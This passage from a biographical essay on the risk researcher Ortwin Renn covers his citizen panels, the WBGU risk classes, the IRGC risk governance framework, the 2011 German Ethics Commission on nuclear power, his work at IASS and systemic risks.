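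*Public Participation in Hazard Management* (Renn, Webler and Johnson, 1991) describes how nine experts met for a Group Delphi and agreed that the state's rules were strict enough for every contaminant except lead. Renn's team then organised two panels for two weekends in November. One consisted of randomly selected citizens and the farm's neighbours, and the other of local and regional interest groups. The team paid participants no fee because it feared that Americans would take it for a bribe. When it asked participants to sign contracts, as in Germany, they objected that this was legalistic.

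On the first weekend the two panels merged and changed the agenda. On the second, many more people came, and they decided to carry on without the organisers. They recommended rejecting the project, and Rutgers withdrew it.

The experts had expected residents to worry about smells, traffic and groundwater. Residents were more concerned that their farming community would become known as a waste dump, that pollutants would slowly damage the farmland, and that a small experiment would grow into a large disposal programme. Neither Rutgers nor the county had such plans, but the county had decided only weeks earlier to put a landfill near the farm. The team had not appointed a local coordinator, who could have warned it about this.

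Renn and colleagues attributed much of the trouble to political culture. Germans, they wrote, felt honoured to be invited to take part, while Americans expected to be involved and suspected a hidden agenda in any ready-made procedure. That may be partly true, but one case cannot show it, because the team had also changed several other things. It had invited all the neighbours, dropped the fee and split the meeting into two weekends. The question was different too. The German cells chose among four national policies, whereas the New Jersey panel considered one unwanted project, and the department was asking only about the conditions for a permit.

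Renn's next siting dispute, in the Swiss canton of Aargau, had a very different result. In 1992 the canton's building department asked Renn's group at ETH Zurich to help it find a landfill site in the east of the canton. During 1993 four panels of citizens from the several candidate communities visited the possible sites, questioned experts and ranked the sites against criteria they had chosen themselves. Each panel reached a consensus. The cantonal government accepted the outcome and went on to the next stage of licensing.

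The Aargau panels could not reject every site, because refusing a landfill at one meant putting it at another, and every candidate community had people present to argue against an unfair choice. In New Jersey, residents lost nothing by refusing. The comparison suggests that the range of options matters at least as much as culture, though Swiss citizens are also more used than most to deciding local questions themselves.

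### Limits and critics

Renn's team acknowledged the weaknesses of random selection. Only about 20% of the people it invited to the energy cells came. The participants resembled the population in age, sex and education, but hardly any self-employed people could spare four days, and there were slightly too many pensioners, housewives and public servants. People willing to discuss energy for four days may also be more interested in politics than their neighbours, which a comparison of age and education would not reveal. Albrecht and colleagues said that nobody could infer the views of the whole country from the votes. Renn, Stegelmann and colleagues (1985) reported "serious problems and drawbacks" in using random samples to judge policy in another account of the study, *The empirical investigation of citizens' preferences with respect to four energy scenarios*, and wanted them solved before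 anyone used the method more widely.

Even a perfect sample would not suit every dispute. If a project harms one district for the benefit of all the others, people drawn at random have no right to bargain on behalf of that district. The 1993 article also advises against panels for yes-or-no questions, since participants tend to choose the easy answer and reject anything new. It acknowledges that the information given to participants is always biased, however carefully experts from different camps check it.

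Accountability is a more basic problem. Voters can remove a politician who makes a bad decision, but a panel has disbanded by the time the result is known. Renn therefore insisted that panels should only advise. This answers the objection, but it also lets an authority ignore advice it dislikes. Renn and colleagues asked sponsors to promise at least to consider the advice seriously, and warned against working for sponsors with hidden agendas.

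A scientific advisory board reviewed the energy study, and several reviewers published their criticisms in 1986. According to Renn and colleagues' summary, the reviewers valued the first two steps but disagreed about the citizen panels. Some doubted that untrained people could handle complex data. Others, including the political scientist Ulrich von Alemann, objected that panels were open to manipulation and bypassed organised interests. Günter Wiswede, who had reviewed Renn's doctorate, thought instead that panels made complicated issues manageable. All the reviewers accepted that panels were good research instruments and competent on local questions such as the route of a road, but they disagreed about whether panels' recommendations should carry any weight in national policy.

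The energy study gives some support to both sides of the debate over citizens' competence. Participants misread probabilities, and Albrecht and colleagues reported that they largely ignored indirect social effects and arguments that required them to compare quantities, such as the cost of saving energy and the cost of supplying it. But they also reasonably questioned the commission's assumption that the four paths were equally workable.

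Interest groups were the main opponents in practice. An environmental association or an industrial federation that already has access to ministers gains little by handing the decision to 25 citizens. Renn and colleagues thought that such groups would agree only in certain circumstances, such as when a stalemate was hurting all of them, when they expected to win, or when the authority was strong enough to impose the procedure.

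### From the Stuttgart centre to DIALOGIK

The procedure needs an institution to run it, because it involves analysts, experts, facilitators and citizens who are paid for several days of their time. From 1993 Renn had one in Stuttgart, the technology assessment centre of the state of Baden-Württemberg, which combined research on technology with public discussion of it. One of its projects was a cooperative discourse in the northern Black Forest, where interest groups and randomly chosen citizens advised the region on how to treat its household waste and where to build the treatment plants.

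The centre depended on the state, which closed it at the end of 2003 to save money. DIALOGIK, which Renn had co-founded that June, and ZIRN, which opened at the university in 2005, together covered much of the centre's old work. The new arrangement no longer relied on one state grant, but DIALOGIK, as a non-profit company, has to find clients or research funds for each project. It has still outlived both the centre and ZIRN.

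## Advising governments and directing the Potsdam institute

From 1996 to 2000, while he was helping to run the technology assessment centre in Stuttgart, Renn sat on the German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU). Its members are scientists who advise the federal government on global environmental problems. Its 1998 report, *World in Transition* (WBGU, 1998), was about risk, and working on it gave Renn a chance to turn research on public judgement into a procedure for officials.

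### Six classes of risk

The council had to deal with hazards as different as nuclear accidents, floods, epidemics and climate change, and it thought that no single strategy could suit them all. It therefore sorted them into six classes and recommended a strategy for each. Klinke and Renn (1999), in *Prometheus Unbound*, explained the reasoning at greater length. Andreas Klinke was a researcher attached to the council, and the two men noted that they had been mainly responsible for the classification. They used eight criteria:

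- the probability of the harm
- its size
- how uncertain those two estimates are
- how widely the harm would spread
- how long it would last
- whether anyone could undo it
- how long it would take to appear
- how much protest and conflict the risk causes

Technical risk includes only the first two. Klinke and Renn justified the others by citing research on risk perception, so the assessment came to include things that engineers had often treated as public misunderstanding.

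Assessors first use the criteria to place a risk in one of three areas. In the normal area, which includes hydroelectric plants and household waste tips, the possible damage is limited and well understood. Klinke and Renn accepted the technical formula there, with an ordinary comparison of risks and benefits. In the intermediate area, the damage could be extreme or the estimates are too uncertain to rely on, so governments should take special precautions. Risks in the prohibited area, such as a nuclear winter, are so serious that governments should normally ban whatever causes them, unless society agrees that the benefits are worth it. The council wanted to bring risks down into the normal area, where officials can manage them routinely, rather than eliminate them.

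The eight criteria allow a huge number of combinations, so Klinke and Renn kept six that occur in practice and named them after figures in Greek mythology. Damocles dined under a sword that hung by a thread. The one-eyed Cyclops stands for risks of which only one side can be seen, the size but not the probability. Cassandra gave correct warnings that nobody believed. The strategies below follow the summary in the federal government's reply to the council (Bundesregierung 2000).

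| Class | Probability | Damage | Other extreme feature | Example | Main strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damocles | Low | High | – | Nuclear power, large chemical plants | Reduce the possible damage, make systems robust, prepare for disasters |
| Cyclops | Uncertain | High | – | Earthquakes, floods, AIDS | Research, monitoring, international disaster planning |
| Pythia | Uncertain | Uncertain | – | BSE, some genetically modified plants | Basic research, limited permits, compensation funds |
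| Pandora | Uncertain | Uncertain | Lasting, widespread damage | DDT and other long-lived pollutants | Find substitutes, confine use to small areas |
| Cassandra | High | High | Long delay | Gradual climate change | International agreements, limits on quantities |
| Medusa | Low | Low | Strong public alarm | Electromagnetic fields | Build trust, research, communication |

Nuclear power shows how the scheme works. A severe reactor accident would do enormous damage but is so improbable that its technical risk may look ordinary. Under the council's scheme, the size of the possible damage alone takes nuclear power out of the normal area. Because the probability is already very low, the council recommended that engineers first look for designes in which even the worst accident would do less damage. Operators should then make plants better able to withstand surprises, and the authorities should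 still prepare for an accident. The council said that a risk's class alone could not show whether it was acceptable, so the scheme does not settle whether a country should have nuclear power.

A hazard's class depends heavily on how experts describe it. Gradual climate change is a Cassandra risk, but Klinke and Renn put sudden, self-reinforcing warming under Pythia, and the council put a collapse of the Gulf Stream under Cyclops. That is reasonable, since the three call for different policies, but the experts have then made important choices before they apply any of the criteria.

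Medusa is the most doubtful class. A risk belongs there if the public fears it much more than the experts do, so the experts' view is the standard, as it had been at Jülich. A danger that scientists have underestimated will look like a Medusa risk until there is better evidence. British officials might well have put BSE there before 1996, when they were still assuring people that beef was safe. The council did leave the people affected to make the final decision about how much weight to give poorly supported fears.

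In its April 2000 reply, the government welcomed the report as a basis for setting priorities. It agreed that more countries should make polluters pay for environmental damage even when they are not at fault. On the recommendations as a whole, it promised only to examine them and take up the suitable ones.

### The risk governance framework

The six classes were for global environmental risks. In 2005 Renn chaired a team that wrote a more general procedure for the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), a foundation in Geneva. IRGC (2017) describes it as a framework that users can adapt to many kinds of risk. It has four phases, with communication throughout. A plan to put up a mobile phone mast near a school can illustrate the procedure.

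1. **Pre-assessment.** The people involved establish what the problem is. The phone company may think it is about radiation limits, while parents may think it is about who chose the site.
2. **Appraisal.** Scientists estimate the physical harm. Social scientists separately study what people are worried about and what social or economic effects the mast might have.
3. **Evaluation.** The authority decides whether the risk is acceptable as it stands, tolerable if somebody reduces it, or intolerable.
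4. **Management.** The authority chooses measures, carries them out and checks the results. It might move the mast or limit its power, and it has to consider whether a new site would create other risks.

The concern assessment in the appraisal phase was the main addition to ordinary practice. In *Risk Governance*, a talk at a European Union workshop in Brussels in January 2011, Renn (2011) complained that most risk management left such steps out. He wanted to include people's social constructions of risk but avoid a "relativist view of knowledge". Parents' views about the mast therefore count as evidence about their concerns, but not about what radiation does to the body.

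In the framework, the number of participants also depends on the kind of risk. Agency staff can handle a simple risk themselves. They should bring in outside experts if the causes are complex, and affected interest groups as well if the science is seriously uncertain. The wider public should take part when people disagree about values or about what the evidence means. Renn's cooperative discourse is one way of organising such participation.

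One objection is that somebody has to classify the risk before anyone knows who should take part. An agency that wants a quiet procedure can call the mast a complex technical matter and invite only radiation experts. To address this, IRGC tells users to involve stakeholders early, in assessing a risk as well as in managing it, and to communicate as openly as possible. This helps if the agency is acting in good faith, but the agency still chooses whom to invite first.

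In *Risk governance*, van Asselt and Renn also asked whether the term involved a major change in how people handle risks or was "just a new fashion". They defended it as a name for the many ways in which individuals and institutions, not only a single authority, deal with risk. That is a fair description of modern decision-making, but it doesn't show that agencies decide better when they follow the framework. The framework's original publication included three brief case studies, according to the reprint in Renn (2008), and a book of further cases followed. Such cases can show that the procedure is usable and can identify neglected questions, but showing that it improves decisions would require comparing agencies that use it with agencies that don't.

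According to a CV from Tongji University, Renn also chaired a temporary federal commission on reforming risk management from 2002 to 2004 and sat on the science and technology advisory council of the European Commission's president in 2014–2015. IASS names the president as José Manuel Barroso, who left office in the autumn of 2014, so Renn could have advised him for only part of that time.

### The Ethics Commission after Fukushima

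On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. The German government, which had given the country's reactors much longer operating lives the year before, ordered the seven oldest to shut down temporarily and kept an eighth, at Krümmel, out of service. Chancellor Angela Merkel also appointed an Ethics Commission on a Safe Energy Supply, which worked from 4 April to 28 May.

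Klaus Töpfer, a former environment minister, and Matthias Kleiner, an engineer, chaired the commission. Renn was one of the other 15 members, along with the sociologist Ulrich Beck, a cardinal, a Protestant bishop, an industrialist and a trade union leader. None of the 17 was a reactor specialist. Their task was to work out the ethical basis for a decision on energy and draw practical conclusions from it.

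The members disagreed about nuclear power, and their report, *Deutschlands Energiewende* (Ethik-Kommission Sichere Energieversorgung, 2011), sets out two positions. On the categorical view, nobody has the right to expose others to a disaster without limits in space or time, so it is wrong to weigh such a disaster against benefits. Engineers usually learn from accidents, but on this view society must not learn about the worst nuclear accident by having one. On the comparative view, every source of energy has risks, and the right choice is the one with the best balance of risks and benefits. That balance can differ between countries and change over time.

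The commission did not try to settle this dispute. It found that both views led to the same policy, because it believed that Germany could replace nuclear power with less risky sources. Someone who only compares risks will want to make that change if the alternatives are safer, as will someone who rejects nuclear power on principle.

The two camps also agreed on technical risk. They thought it rational to consider probabilities, but denied that reason requires anyone to judge risks by expected losses alone. A person may reasonably consider one huge accident worse than many small ones with the same expected losses. Many of the pupils in Renn's poisoned water experiment had answered as if they agreed.

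The commission also had less confidence in the engineers' figures than the advisory council had in 1998, when the council described the causes of reactor accidents as comparatively well understood. Fukushima had shown that such calculations are valid only if their assumptions are correct, for example about how high a tsunami can be. In the commission's view, the accident had brought people's perception of the risks of nuclear power closer to reality, although the risks themselves had not changed.

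The report doesn't attribute passages to individual members, so it is hard to tell how much of this came from Renn. The argument against relying on the technical formula is close to what he had written since 1981. But Beck and the philosopher Weyma Lübbe had also worked on risk, so the resemblance is weak evidence that Renn drafted it.

The commission's main recommendation was that Germany phase out nuclear power within ten years, sooner if possible. The eight reactors already out of service, with a capacity of 8.5 gigawatts, should stay closed. The others should run only until less risky sources could replace them, and close in an order based on each plant's remaining risk and its importance to the regional grid. The commission wanted a parliamentary commissioner to check progress every year. It also proposed a national forum and local citizens' dialogues on the energy transition, which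 fitted Renn's work on participation, though again the report doesn't show who suggested them.

In *Das Restrisiko aktualisieren*, a newspaper article from the first days of the commission's work, Ströhlein (2011) objected that governments appoint ethics commissions to provide ideological cover for difficult political decisions. The objection has some force, because the government had already stopped the oldest reactors, and the commission had less than eight weeks and admitted to working under great time pressure. But the commission's answer may still be right even if the government wanted it for political reasons. Some members had no objection to nuclear power in principle, and the commission gave reasons that anyone can check.

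The policy came only partly from the shock of one accident. In *The Ethics of Nuclear Energy*, Schreurs, another member, describes how Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima each reduced public support for nuclear power. The decline was not steady, since Renn had found that West German support recovered after Three Mile Island.

Energy researchers had a different complaint. In May 2011, before the report appeared, Wagner, Bolt and Fritz urged the commission to make more use of their results in an open letter, *Forschung und Entwicklung bieten Lösungen für ein nachhaltiges Energiesystem* (2011). Harald Bolt wrote for Renn's old research centre at Jülich.

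Their point matters because the compromise depends on the empirical claim that safer replacements were available. The commission wrote that nearly all studies found lower health and environmental risks for renewable energy and energy saving than for nuclear power. It made a weaker claim for fossil fuels, and only on condition that Germany kept to its climate targets. But closing a reactor early may mean burning more coal until enough wind and solar power is available, and coal smoke kills people every year even without an accident. On the comparative view, the right date for closing a reactor therefore depends on what will replace it. The commission recognised this conflict and said that Germany should not simply switch to fossil fuels or imported nuclear electricity, but it did not say which risk to accept if the replacements came late.

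Parliament voted that summer to close the last reactors by the end of 2022. They shut down in April 2023, almost twelve years after the report.

### Directing the Potsdam institute

Töpfer had also been the founding director of IASS, and Renn joined its board a few months after Töpfer left. By April 2016 Renn was one of four directors, with the atmospheric scientist Mark Lawrence, the political scientist Patrizia Nanz and the administrator Katja Carson. IASS (2016) announced that the four would run the institute as a team.

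The institute's future was insecure because it depended on fixed-term project funding. Renn's duties included preparing it for an evaluation by the German Science and Humanities Council, which advises the federal and state governments on research institutions. The council's evaluation was positive. On 1 January 2023, the day after Renn left, IASS became the Research Institute for Sustainability (RIFS) and received permanent funding as part of the GFZ geoscience centre in Potsdam, which belongs to the Helmholtz Association, Germany's largest research organisation. In 2022 the institute had received about nine million euros from the federal and state governments.

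At Renn's farewell party, Lawrence gave him "a very large part of the credit" for the evaluation (IASS, 2022). Praise on such occasions tends to be generous, and Renn shared the work with his fellow directors and staff. Still, he had come with the task of securing the institute's future, and it was secure when he left.

In exchange, the institute gave up some independence. IASS's *A flagship in the German sustainability landscape* (2022) reports that several speakers at that year's anniversary ceremony hoped the institute would keep its freedom inside the much larger organisation. Tobias Dünow, a state secretary in Brandenburg's science ministry, said that scientists should not serve society by generating acceptance, a worry Renn had already faced at Jülich.

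From 2016 Renn also chaired and coordinated ENavi, a research consortium on the energy transition that studied how to link parts of the energy system, such as electricity, heating and transport. According to the Research Institute for Sustainability, he joined the steering committee of the federal government's science platform for climate protection in 2019. In 2021 he became chair of the scientific board of a national citizens' assembly on climate policy, which was similar to the panels he had been organising since 1982 but much larger.

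### Systemic risks and simultaneous crises

When he arrived in Potsdam, Renn said he wanted above all to study systemic risks. A systemic risk spreads through connected systems and can damage functions that society depends on. A factory fire is usually a conventional risk, because the damage stays near the factory. But if the factory is the only supplier of a part that hospitals everywhere need, the fire becomes a systemic risk. In a 2016 article, Renn called systemic risks "the new kid on the block".

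He returned to the subject in a lecture at the Catholic Academy in Hohenheim on 24 June 2025. His slides, *Gefühlte Angst oder echte Bedrohung?* (Renn, 2025), list the features of systemic risks. These risks are complex, and they cross borders and spread from one sector to another. Their causes and effects are hard to predict, and people interpret them in conflicting ways. Many also have tipping points, beyond which a small change has a very large effect. The first error may therefore be irreversible, which makes trial and error a poor way to manage them. The advisory council had given a similar warning about global risks in 1998.

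In the lecture, Renn applied these ideas to "polycrises", simultaneous crises that affect one another. He distinguished contagion, where crises worsen each other at the same time, from cascades, where one sets off the next. He warned that solving one crisis can aggravate another. Germany's nuclear exit is a possible example, since it removed the risk of a reactor accident but made it harder to cut carbon emissions quickly.

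He also argued that people's instincts are badly suited to such risks. Fear helps people react quickly to an immediate threat, but they partly underestimate systemic risks and partly dismiss them as inevitable. They also worry more about safety as their lives become safer. In Germany, deaths in road accidents fell from nearly 21,000 in 1972 to fewer than 3,000 in 2023, and fatal accidents at work fell from 4,893 in 1960 to 381 in 2023. Renn thought that Germans still overestimated the danger from accidents, crime and chemicals in food, and underestimated germs and political risks. He proposed combining expert analysis with round tables and citizens' assemblies, much as in cooperative discourse.

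His examples of systemic risks included climate change, species loss, corruption, political extremism, international injustice and threats to cultural identity. Climate change fits his description very well, but it is much less clear that a threat to cultural identity has a tipping point or spreads from one sector to another. If the term covers almost every serious social problem, it does little to help governments decide which ones need special treatment.

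### Digitalisation and artificial intelligence

The Hohenheim list did not include artificial intelligence, but its absence from a slide is little evidence of what Renn thinks of it. He named echo chambers, where people hear only views they already share, as one obstacle to communicating about risk. At IASS, he also studied how digitalisation affects sustainable development.

In an earlier essay, Renn used forecasts of the information society to show how uncertain the future is. The essay appeared in *Technik, Folgen, Abschätzung* (Renn, Saretzki and colleagues, 2014), a magazine issue on technology assessment. Forecasters who agreed about the technical trends disagreed about whether life in a largely virtual society would be good. Some expected paradise, while others expected people to lose their privacy, creativity and sense of reality.

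In the same essay Renn argued that people are always responsible for a technology's effects, because a technology is used only when some person or organisation wants to use it. He allowed one exception, a self-reproducing robot, which he called science fiction.
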